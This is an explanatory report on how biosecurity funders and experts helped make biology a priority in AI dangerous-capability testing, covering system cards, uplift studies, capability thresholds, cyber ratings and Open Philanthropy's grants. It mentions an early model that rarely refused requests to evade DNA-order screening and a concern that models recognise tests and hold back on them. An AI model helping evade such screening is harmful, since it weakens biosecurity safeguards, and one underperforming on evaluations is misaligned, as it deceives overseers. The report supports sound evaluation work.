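# How biosecurity funders and experts helped make biology a priority in AI risk assessment

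## What does it mean to say that biology comes first in AI assessment, and is it true?

AI developers test their most advanced models before release, partly to find out whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. Most of these tests cover three domains: biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems (cyber), and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to do AI research with little human help. Biology has had a reputation for coming first, as the domain that developers tested most and where they first tightened their safeguards. Much of the biology work came from a fairly small set of funders, organisations and people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and careers do the most good. The larger question is whether these people made biology a priority, but that question only arises if biology really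 was a priority, which depends a good deal on what one counts.

### Tests, uplift and the people involved

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The simplest are question sets with an answer key. In the most elaborate, a developer gives experts a model for a day or two, sets them a task, and has other experts grade what they produce. Developers publish the results in a *system card*, the document released with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.

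A model may refuse a request that it is able to fulfill, so testers who want to measure ability often want a version with the refusals removed. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio examined an unreleased variant of the OpenAI model that had no biological safeguards. It also checked whether variants with safeguards refused dangerous requests.

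*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as internet search. Suppose volunteers are randomly assigned to two groups to plan a laboratory procedure. One group uses a search engine and averages 30 points out of 100. The other has the model as well and averages 45, so the uplift is 15 points, or a factor of 1.5. The score of 45 alone would be weak evidence of uplift, because the volunteers might have reached it without the model. A model's high marks on a virology exam are even weaker evidence, because a novice with perfect instructions may lack the *tacit knowledge*, or practical skill learned by doing, to carry them out in the laboratory.

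Comparison groups take money and time, so testers sometimes settle for estimates. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the results of one such exercise from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026. Experts worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Graders judged that reproducing the resulting reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4. Thirteen participants in the first scenario and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. If a working day is eight hours, the graders' figure implies a speed-up of about seven and a half times. But the graders were guessing how long the work would have taken,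 with no comparison group to check against. The speed-up is also an odd measure of uplift, because no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility and the plans probably would not work.

*Biosecurity* is work to prevent, detect and respond to harmful biological events, especially deliberate or accidental releases. It overlaps with *biosafety*, the everyday practice of protecting laboratory workers and their neighbours from infection with sealed cabinets, air filters and rules about who may handle which organism. Both deal with accidental spills, but biosecurity also covers the risk that someone steals a pathogen or makes one at home. *Military biodefence* has the narrower aim of keeping troops working after a biological attack, for which armed forces develop vaccines, detectors and protective suits. *Global catastrophic biological risk* is also a narrower category, limited to the risk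 of events so large that governments and societies could not contain them. An outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease on farms, for example, is a biosecurity problem but falls far short of a global catastrophe.

Part of the effective altruism movement gives priority to risks of human extinction, including engineered pandemics and uncontrollable AI, so the same people tend to work in both fields. The most important funder here is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and it was making biosecurity grants years before chatbots could discuss virology.

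Funders are one of five kinds of actor. Policy institutes, such as the RAND Corporation and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, analyse threats and advise governments. Contractors and other outside testers, such as SecureBio, build or run tests. Developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, decide which results lead to action. State testing institutes, of which the UK AI Security Institute is the best known, examine models for governments. "The network" is shorthand for the funders, grantees and people who link effective-altruist biosecurity with AI safety. The term does not imply that anyone directs them all, and developers and governments also employ many biologists with no connection to the network.

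### Counting tests, pages and hours

The obvious way to measure which domain is "most assessed" is to count the tests in a system card. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, sorts the evaluations by domain. Biology has three evaluation headings: tests for the "High" level of capability, tests for the "Critical" level above it, and additional assessments for information only. Cyber and AI self-improvement have two each. These counts may not reflect the number of tests, since one heading may cover a single test or a dozen.

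The extra heading for biology is probably there because OpenAI rates the model High in that domain and tests for both High and Critical. In cyber, OpenAI already rates the model Critical, so it doesn't need to test for High. A domain may get more tests when its rating is still uncertain, so a long list of biology tests may reflect uncertainty as much as concern.

The gap is much wider in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026), which names eight biology tests and gives cyber and self-improvement one heading each. This is poor evidence of a general priority, because GPT-Rosalind-6 is a model for life-science research and OpenAI would examine its biology closely however it ranked the dangers. Some of the eight tests cover laboratory practice, such as a set of open-ended questions on protocols and another on troubleshooting virology experiments. Others require predictions,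 such as how a protein will function.

The content of a biology chapter matters as much as the number of entries. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, locates the biology material on pages 7 to 22 and picks out several tests that were new to him. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. Seven academics supplied the 21 results used as answers, all unpublished, so the model cannot have read them. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and graders score accuracy and novelty separately. In a third test, from the firm Sequitur Research, the model runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms, with no human steering once it has begun. The work includes handling samples and recovering from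 its own mistakes.

These may not be dangerous-capability evaluations at all. OpenAI labels all three exploratory. Bio-Probe is close to a test of scientific judgement, and most laboratories would welcome a model that did well on it. OpenAI justifies EUREKA-Bench by arguing that scientific creativity might open routes to harm that nobody has thought to test for. That is reasonable, but the same argument would justify testing almost any scientific skill. OpenAI has not yet decided what result in the simulated laboratory would be worrying. A count that includes such tests is a decent indicator of how much attention biology gets, but a bad indicator of how many tests a model must pass before release.

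The count also depends on what biology is compared with. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the chapters on alignment (whether the model does what its developers and users intend) and monitorability (whether people can follow its reasoning well enough to catch misbehaviour) run from page 20 to page 70, before the chapter on dangerous capabilities. Those fifty-odd pages are about three times what biology gets in the card that followed two months later. So "biology comes first" can only be a claim about tests of dangerous capability, since it is plainly wrong about safety testing in general for OpenAI's recent models.

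Hours of outside expert time would be another measure, and here biology does very well. If every participant in the two Mythos 5.2 scenarios used the full 16 hours, the exercise took 512 hours of skilled work before anyone graded a page. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered first findings four days later, got new versions of the model on 6 November and handed in its final report on 13 November. OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw ideas for new biological threats out of a version without safeguards, using short and open-ended prompts as an ignorant attacker might. (They found it weak at this. In the verdict that Turner quotes, the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into anything novel.)

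Cyber tests need far fewer people to run. A tester can build an imitation company network once, then run one model after another against it overnight while the computer records whether each attack worked. Ethics and law rule out testing the real task with a pathogen, so biology testers use harmless substitutes and expert opinion, both of which take a lot of people's time. Biology therefore takes more expert hours for reasons that have little to do with how anyone ranks the dangers.

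Staff numbers at state institutes and money spent would better measure priority in the ordinary sense, because a salary spent on one domain cannot be spent on another. They are also the hardest measures to compare across domains. One engineer may write the testing software for every domain, and a developer's spending on biology includes the filters that screen conversations as well as the tests. Ranking the domains by either measure would require accounts that separate them in a consistent way.

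### The first thresholds that developers acted on

The remaining measure, on which 2025 gives a clear result, is the domain in which a developer first changed its conduct because it decided that a model might have crossed a *capability threshold*. Developers' safety policies define these thresholds as levels of ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards.

Anthropic acted first. On 22 May 2025, it announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3. The measures on the model's use were aimed narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with biology as the main concern, and a second set of measures protected the model against theft. Anthropic switched the protections on as a precaution. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold requiring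 them, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate software for its user. In the system card, OpenAI treated it as High in the biological and chemical domain and activated the corresponding safeguards. High meant that the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was taking a precautionary approach.

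So within about two months two rival developers had tightened their safeguards over biology, though neither had proof that its model had crossed the relevant threshold. This is the best evidence that biology comes first. A sceptic can reasonably answer that a developer has to write a threshold before a model can cross it, and that acting on "we cannot rule it out" favours whichever domain has the most tests that a model can start to pass. Both points seem right, but they concern why biology came first and don't change the fact that it did.

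### How far cyber had caught up by late 2026

OpenAI's later ratings make the change easy to follow, because the company uses one ladder for all three domains.

| OpenAI release | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, as a precaution | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

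The middle row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), in which the company rated all three models in that family High in both biology and cyber. The last row comes from the GPT-6.2 card, whose ratings Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in full in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Cyber overtook biology between those two cards. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presented GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cyber. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

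Biology is the only category whose rating has not changed. Ability can change without changing the rating, but the detailed results show little sign of this. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra compared with earlier models and no distinct step up in biological ability. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own scores in much the same way, with a slight fall on the High-level tests and a small net gain on the Critical-level ones. He doubts that the model belongs at Critical in biology, but isn't very sure. He also worries that models now recognise tests and may hold back on them. If they do, flat scores are weaker evidence that biological ability has not risen.

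The ratings in the table show where OpenAI thinks its models have changed most, which since the summer of 2026 has been cyber. They don't rank the fields by danger. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about help to a novice, while its Critical threshold in cyber is about what a model can do by itself. These thresholds differ in the kind of harm, in who has to be involved and in how a tester could confirm them, so a step up in one field may not equal a step up in the other.

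Government testing supports the same conclusion. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated company network on which a model practises attacks. The institute reported that both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The builders had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, and both models did original security research to get through. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July, had never taken over the network. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

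Some conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. The models had their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had planned. The institute still thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, adds that the institute had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer". The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. Biology has no comparable result in which a model completes an entire dangerous task, or a close imitation of one, and is scored automatically.

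Government access to models has also widened. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see the strongest models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Thirty days is long enough for either biology or cybersecurity testing, since SecureBio needed 18 days from first access to final report and GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours on the British cyber range. Early access is therefore evidence that governments take testing more seriously, but only weak evidence about which danger they put first.

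Biology and cybersecurity are more evenly matched in safeguards than in ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with two routes to the less restricted Mythos, one for organisations in the life sciences and one for cyber. In May 2025 Anthropic's special protections on use had been about weapons of mass destruction, above all biological ones, but eighteen months later cyber had its own access route alongside biology's.

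Biology testing still finds problems that a tester who had moved on to cybersecurity would miss. SecureBio's most consequential finding about GPT-6.2 Astra concerned its refusals. Companies that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for, and in one SecureBio test, a model receives requests for help evading that screening. With the outer layer of filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, whereas earlier models had refused under the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

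Biology came first in AI assessment in 2025, but as of 5 December 2026 that is only partly true. Its priority in 2025 is best established for safeguards, which Anthropic and OpenAI tightened for biology before any other domain. Whether biology also had the most tests that year is unclear and depends on what counts as a single test. Biology still takes up a great deal of expert time and has one more evaluation heading than cyber in OpenAI's latest system card, but cyber has the higher rating and much more alarming results.

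## What did Open Philanthropy's money change in biosecurity?

Biosecurity had been a working policy field in the United States for about seventeen years when Open Philanthropy began making grants in it. The epidemiologist D.A. Henderson, who had led the global campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded the field's best-known institute, now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in 1998. The Center's *Our History* describes it as the first nongovernmental organisation to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. The Center belonged to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) for years and moved to Johns Hopkins University shortly before Open Philanthropy gave it $16 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy's money made a very large difference to this institute and a few like it, but almost none to the field's overall budget, most of which comes from the federal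 government.

### War games, anthrax letters and federal money

The Center became known for exercises in which former officials act out a crisis. Dark Winter, in June 2001, simulated a smallpox attack on the United States, and the Center says it strongly influenced the government's decision to buy a national stockpile of smallpox vaccine. That claim is plausible but hard to check, because someone mailed anthrax to American newsrooms and senators a few months later, and fear of another attack might well have led the government to buy the vaccine anyway. In Atlantic Storm, in 2005, former senior officials played heads of state during a smallpox attack by terrorists.

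Federal money followed quickly. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes a $2.9 billion bioterrorism appropriation that became law on 10 January 2002. Of this, $1.1 billion was for preparedness, disease surveillance, laboratory networks and spare hospital capacity. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) reports that Presidents Bush and Obama and both parties in Congress supported the build-up. A 2014 article, *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, puts the government's investment in civilian biodefence since 2001 at about $79 billion.

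Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity*, the funder's first study of the field, cites an estimate by the Center's researchers that federal civilian spending on the field came to about $5.6 billion in 2012. Only $478 million went to programmes solely for biodefence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health received about $1.3 billion each, mainly for preparedness and research. The size of the field therefore depends on whether general disaster planning and ordinary infectious-disease science count as biosecurity.

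The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation was the main private funder in those years. It began funding biosecurity before the anthrax letters and spent $44.1 million on it between 2000 and 2010. The foundation says it funded the Center, Interpol's training of police forces in bioterrorism prevention, and the Fink Committee report on biological research that others could misuse. It also says its programme drew so much attention to biological threats that federal biodefence funding rose by more than 2,000 percent over the decade, but the anthrax letters are a much better explanation for most of that rise.

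Paula Olsiewski, a programme director at Sloan, made a narrower claim in an interview with GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. She said that federal guidance on tracking sales of potentially dangerous DNA came about partly because of Sloan's work (GiveWell, *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013*, 2013). This claim is easier to believe, and a later funder with tens of millions of dollars could hope to achieve a similar result.

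The Gates Foundation was a minor funder of biosecurity at this stage. It joined the Rockefeller Foundation and the Skoll Global Threats Fund in funding a project to connect regional disease-surveillance networks. Rockefeller had its own $21 million surveillance programme from 2008 to 2011, and the Skoll fund spent about $1.5 million on biosecurity in 2011. The Gates Foundation made a far larger commitment in early 2017, as a founder of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People* reported that the coalition's founders had quickly raised about $490 million. This was many times what Open Philanthropy was giving, but it was for vaccines against viruses such as MERS and Lassa, so policy institutes could not expect much of it.

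By 2013 private funding for policy work had declined. Olsiewski told GiveWell that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had left the field, as Sloan had. Olsiewski thought that political interest peaks after an attack and fades when several years pass without another. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, October 6, 2014* (2014), Gronvall, a senior researcher at the Center, reports fewer conferences on risky research than before, because foundations and the government had both cut back. But Gronvall still counted MacArthur among the funders, so foundations may not have withdrawn as completely as Olsiewski thought.

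### How biosecurity reached the top of the list

Open Philanthropy's first study was what it called a shallow investigation, based mainly on conversations with four people: Olsiewski, Jennifer Olsen of the Skoll fund, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, and the Center's director, Tom Inglesby. Open Philanthropy found no systematic estimates of the risks. It guessed that natural pandemics were the largest current threat and that engineered pathogens could become a greater one over the medium or long term.

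Because the government already spent so much on biosecurity, Open Philanthropy suspected that "some form of advocacy may carry the highest returns". Adding ten million dollars to a federal budget of $5.6 billion increases it by less than 0.2 percent. But if the same ten million pays for research and persuasion that lead the government to spend one percent of its budget better, it improves the use of $56 million. This depends on whether the advice is good and whether the government follows it.

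Four interviews were a thin basis for a programme that would spend hundreds of millions, and two of the four people interviewed had a stake in the answer. Inglesby ran the institute that would receive the largest early grant, and Olsiewski's foundation had funded the institute. I doubt this is a good reason for suspicion, since almost every expert in such a small field was a possible grantee.

 

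Early in 2015 Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first among the global catastrophic risks it had studied. It considered how important each risk was, whether money could achieve anything and how crowded the field was. It judged biology the most likely cause of a massive global disruption, except possibly AI, and was fairly convinced that there were opportunities to improve preparedness. Governments spent heavily on biosecurity but philanthropists did not, and Open Philanthropy doubted that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa would bring in enough new donors to change that.

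In its 2015 ranking, Open Philanthropy placed AI in the second tier, with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, largely for practical reasons. Few researchers or organisations worked on AI risk, and Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to it, so Open Philanthropy was unsure what else to fund. Biosecurity was complicated enough to need a full-time specialist and offered plenty for that specialist to do. The ranking also treated the two risks separately, and the concern about AI was the technology's unintended consequences. Open Philanthropy therefore chose biology for reasons unrelated to AI-assisted weapons, well before anyone tested whether a chatbot could help make one.

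The specialist it hired was Jaime Yassif. Open Philanthropy's *New Team Members* says she came from the US Department of Defense, where she worked on oversight of the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, which helps other countries secure or destroy dangerous weapons. She had also worked on the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to improve countries' defences against epidemics. Before settling its strategy, Open Philanthropy had already supported the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former officials and other experts reviewing American policy.

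### The $16 million grant of 2017

The grant to the Center in January 2017 was Open Philanthropy's largest in biosecurity up to then. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) gives two reasons for the grant: hardly anyone was working on global catastrophic risks from biology, and the field had little independent policy research of any kind. Open Philanthropy thought the Center had strongly influenced policy around the turn of the century, but that its influence had since become harder to see. It blamed this on tight funding, weaker government interest and the Center's reliance on government contracts, which took up senior researchers' time and made candid advice harder to give.

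The $16 million grant provided about $5.3 million a year for three years, equal to the Center's entire previous annual budget. Open Philanthropy expected the budget to rise only to about $8 million, because much of the new money would replace old income. On these figures, the grant would cover about two-thirds of the Center's budget. About $1.5 million a year would let staff stop taking on projects they considered less important. Another $1.3 million would partly replace unrestricted money that UPMC had provided before the move. New staff, including a communications director, would cost $1 million to $1.3 million, and direct project costs would take most of the rest.

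The Center planned to spend about a third of its total funding and staff time on global catastrophic risks, and the rest on general health security and public health preparedness. Open Philanthropy considered this split reasonable, arguing that the systems that stop small outbreaks, such as disease surveillance and the distribution of medicines, are often the ones that would stop a catastrophic outbreak too.

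Open Philanthropy wrote that catastrophic risks seemed to be a lower priority for the Center than for itself, but that the Center was interested in the subject and "open to receiving ongoing input from us". One risk it listed to the grant's success was that the Center might choose projects Open Philanthropy would not have put first. It was not very worried about this, because it planned to work with the Center to identify priorities. The grant was mostly unrestricted, and the Center's staff reviewed the grant page before publication.

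In the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017), Inglesby predicted a "transformative impact" on the Center's work, and the deputy director, Anita Cicero, called the two organisations' goals "a great match". Recipients of large grants tend to speak well of them, but the Center's output also changed in the direction the funder wanted. In August 2017 its scholars published a working definition of global catastrophic biological risk, and the same issue of the journal included an article by Yassif on reducing such risks. According to the Center's own history, the definition prompted a new focus on the subject across the field. The Center's next big exercise, Clade X, was about a global catastrophic biological event.

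Open Philanthropy's money probably explains a good part of this shift, though some of it might have happened anyway, since Inglesby had co-written a paper on pathogens with pandemic potential in 2015. Open Philanthropy had recorded that the subject was a lower priority for the Center than for itself, but within months the Center was defining it for others.

### The grants that followed

The Center received two more large grants, and Open Philanthropy supported similar work at other institutes.

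| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Date or term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Health Security | Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative | $2.7 million | October 2016, three years |
| Center for Health Security | General support and catastrophic risks | $16 million | January 2017, three years |
| Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security | General support | $3.5 million | March 2017, three years |
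| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Catastrophic biological risks | $1.9 million | Three years |
| Center for Health Security | Policy research, advocacy and the leadership programme | $20.2 million | September 2019, three years |
| Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security | General support and projects | $3.6 million in two grants | February and March 2020 |
| Center for Health Security | Biosecurity and catastrophic risks | $10 million | 2023, three years |

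Including two small grants for scholarships, the Center's total is about $49 million, more than Sloan spent on its whole biosecurity programme. The 2019 grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* entry for that year, was worth about $6.7 million a year, and the 2023 grant was worth half as much per year.

The leadership programme is the clearest case of Open Philanthropy replacing government funding. The Defense Department had paid for the programme's first five years and was not planning to renew its support, for reasons unrelated to quality, as Open Philanthropy understood it. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* entry on the programme describes an annual class of about 28 early-career fellows who attend meetings across the field and get to know senior experts. The cost works out at roughly $33,000 per fellow, including activities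 for former fellows. Open Philanthropy believed that a shortage of experts would limit how fast the field could grow, and hoped that some fellows would eventually take leading government posts. Yassif had been a fellow in 2012.

Georgetown's centre had four experts, who relied mainly on government contracts for training and capacity-building abroad. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security* (2017) expected the grant to free slightly more than half of the core staff's time for policy research. The planned projects included a review and financial audit of the Global Health Security Agenda, into which donors were putting hundreds of millions of dollars. Open Philanthropy knew of no independent analysis of how governments were using the money. If the audit improved even a small part of that spending, it would have been worth many times its cost.

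When Open Philanthropy granted $1.9 million to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington security organisation, NTI announced that Yassif was joining its biosecurity team to carry out the projects the money would fund. NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD* later credited her with about $40 million in grants at Open Philanthropy, her previous employer, "which rebuilt the field". The three grants to Johns Hopkins and Georgetown in 2016 and 2017 account for more than half of that sum. "Rebuilt" fairly describes what happened to a few policy institutes, but it is generous for a field in which the government was spending billions.

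### Total giving and the other funders

Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists more than 140 grants totaling over $260 million. Open Philanthropy's older version of the page listed more than 120 grants totaling over $200 million. Open Philanthropy's *Science Supporting Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* describes a separate portfolio of 16 grants, totaling at least $36 million, for research on infectious disease, detection and treatments.

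Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team expects to direct more than $100 million this year, compared with an average of roughly $24 million a year since 2015, according to its *Request for Proposals* (2026). Policy institutes still receive funding, but they now share it with a longer list of projects, including stockpiles of respirators, air disinfection, the screening of DNA orders and safeguards on AI models. Open Philanthropy lists $4.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (formerly the Blue Ribbon panel), $6.5 million for the Council on Strategic Risks and $5.1 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain.

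Several other funders with ties to effective altruism support biosecurity, including Longview Philanthropy, Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* recommended SecureBio and IBBIS, an international biosafety and biosecurity initiative, to donors. The FTX Future Fund also funded the field until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. Founders Pledge says the collapse of FTX-linked philanthropies and the withdrawal of other funders took "millions of dollars" out of the field.

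Coefficient Giving and Founders Pledge both conclude that extreme pandemics deserve more money, but their conclusions are closer to one judgement than to two independent ones. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity work, was one of two outside reviewers of the Founders Pledge report, and its author, Christian Ruhl, now works on Snyder-Beattie's team.

### A small share of a very large budget

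Federal spending is still much larger than Open Philanthropy's. ASPR (2026), the US agency for health emergencies, estimates that the government needs $66.9 billion for medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, between fiscal years 2025 and 2029. Funding at the proposed 2026 level would fall $33.5 billion short, which implies spending of about $6.7 billion a year. The estimate of need doesn't account for competing priorities, so it is closer to a wish list than a budget. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* notes that the plan behind the estimate also covers antimicrobial resistance and chemical, radiological and nuclear threats.

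| Spending | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| Federal medical countermeasures, if funding stays flat | $6.7 billion |
| Federal civilian biodefence, 2012 | $5.6 billion |
| Federal programmes solely for biodefence, 2012 | $478 million |
| Coefficient Giving, expected for 2026 | More than $100 million |
| Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, average since 2015 | $24 million |
| Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to the Center | $5.3 million |
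| The Center's whole budget before that grant | $5.3 million |

The 2017 grant was worth about a thousandth of what the government spent on civilian biodefence in 2012, but as much as the Center's whole budget. A private funder could pay for a large part of the independent expertise that officials, journalists and eventually AI companies might consult, though it could never have bought a noticeable share of the nation's vaccines or laboratories.

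The Center's work on the federal budget shows how useful a small institute can be. For years its researchers published an annual count of health security spending, which the government used and from which Open Philanthropy took its figure of $5.6 billion. Congress later required an official version. According to OMB (2023), the White House budget office must analyse all federal biodefence programmes and prepare an integrated budget every year from fiscal 2023. The Center began its count long before Open Philanthropy funded it, so the funder can't take credit for the count, but it hoped to fund more work of this kind.

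### Did the funder press the Center to talk about catastrophe?

A donor that supplies most of an institute's budget can also influence what the institute says. In December 2023 Politico reported that Nancy Connell, a microbiologist who had worked at the Center, alleged that staff were pressured to frame their work in terms of catastrophic risk. The Center denied it. According to VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*, Politico's reporting on effective altruism in Washington also quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called the arrival of these funders in policy circles "an epic infiltration".

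The 2017 grant page supports part of Connell's account. It shows that Open Philanthropy cared more about catastrophic risks than the Center did, intended to comment on the choice of projects, and saw this as a way to bring the Center's priorities closer to its own. The Georgetown page goes a little further, stating that most of the money left after the three main projects would go to work "chosen in consultation with the Open Philanthropy Project".

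None of this proves that Open Philanthropy pressured individual researchers. Two-thirds of the Center's work was to remain general, the grant was mostly unrestricted, and funders routinely discuss projects with the people they pay. The Center's earlier dependence on government contracts had also restricted it, which was one reason Open Philanthropy funded it. But by the same reasoning, if relying on government money made the Center less candid with the government, relying on one foundation for two-thirds of its budget could make it less candid about the risk that foundation most cared about, even if nobody gave an instruction. The Center's project proposals from 2017 to 2019, with Open Philanthropy's comments on them, would be better evidence than the allegation or the denial.

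## Where did the threat model behind the tests come from?

Most biology tests of AI models rest on one *threat model*, in which someone with little training uses a chatbot to make a pathogen that starts a pandemic. A threat model states who might cause a harm, by what steps, and which step an AI model could make easier. Biosecurity specialists had long worried mainly about governments with weapons programmes, natural outbreaks, and attacks that killed a few people. The idea that a handful of private individuals could cause a global disaster existed before 2017, but a small number of writers gave it its present form after that year. Several of them worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre.

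### A name for the worst outbreaks

In 2017, the Center for Health Security published a definition of global catastrophic biological risks that covers disasters beyond the control of governments and the private sector, whether the cause is nature, accident or intent. ContagionLive's *A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk by Any Other Name* quotes it in full. The Center set no minimum number of deaths. The 2009 influenza pandemic would not count, but HIV/AIDS might, depending on how one reads the definition. Inglesby, the Center's director, told the magazine that many colleagues had already recognised such risks but that the profession had never named them.

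Yassif's article appeared in the same journal issue. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, later defined the risks as events that could damage civilisation severely and perhaps endanger its survival. Yassif and her co-authors judge that COVID-19 did not meet this definition, even though *For the Good of the Globe* puts worldwide excess deaths from the pandemic at about fifteen million in 2020 and 2021.

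A third paper in that issue, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), put a global catastrophe at roughly 100 million deaths. Snyder-Beattie, now at Coefficient Giving, was then at the Future of Humanity Institute. The paper begins with the historical record, which shows how far the new category was from older concerns. In most years of the twentieth century at least one state had an offensive programme, and historians count 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons between 1915 and 2000. Small attacks were common but mostly harmless. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the anthrax letters killed anyone, and the death toll was five. Natural disease killed far more people than state programmes or terrorism, with the 1918 influenza alone killing more than 50 million.

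Nobody has ever caused a biological catastrophe as large as the new definition requires, so anyone studying one had to reason without examples. Most of the profession was not yet studying such catastrophes. In 2017 and 2018, the Center researched how to talk to people about these risks. PreventionWeb's *Risk communication strategies for the very worst of cases* describes the risks as a concern of "a discrete set of scientists and organizations", mostly in Europe and the United States.

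### From governments to small groups

The 2017 definition doesn't single out terrorists, so Yassif and colleagues give a separate argument for focusing on small groups. Governments have the money and trained staff to build terrible weapons, but they seldom have a reason to start a catastrophe that would reach their own people. Some private groups might want such a catastrophe but lack the means to cause it. On this argument, policy should try to influence the intentions of states and limit the capabilities of everyone else. An AI developer limits capabilities when it stops its model from giving dangerous help, which may partly explain why developers took up the small-group threat more readily than the state one.

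The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, put the argument in its most general form in 2019. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. One ball might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who work for a year. If they end up with a single small nuclear device, most of the world's cities would probably survive the spread of that technology. If they end up with a biological agent that can kill billions from one release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. The skill and effort are the same in both cases, but the outcomes differ because a disease, unlike a bomb, spreads by itself.

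Bostrom also assumes an "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Such people can be extremely rare and still matter if enough people have the means. But the five-person team is a thought experiment, and Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn holds a black ball. The paper gives no evidence that a weapon this easy to make and this destructive is possible.

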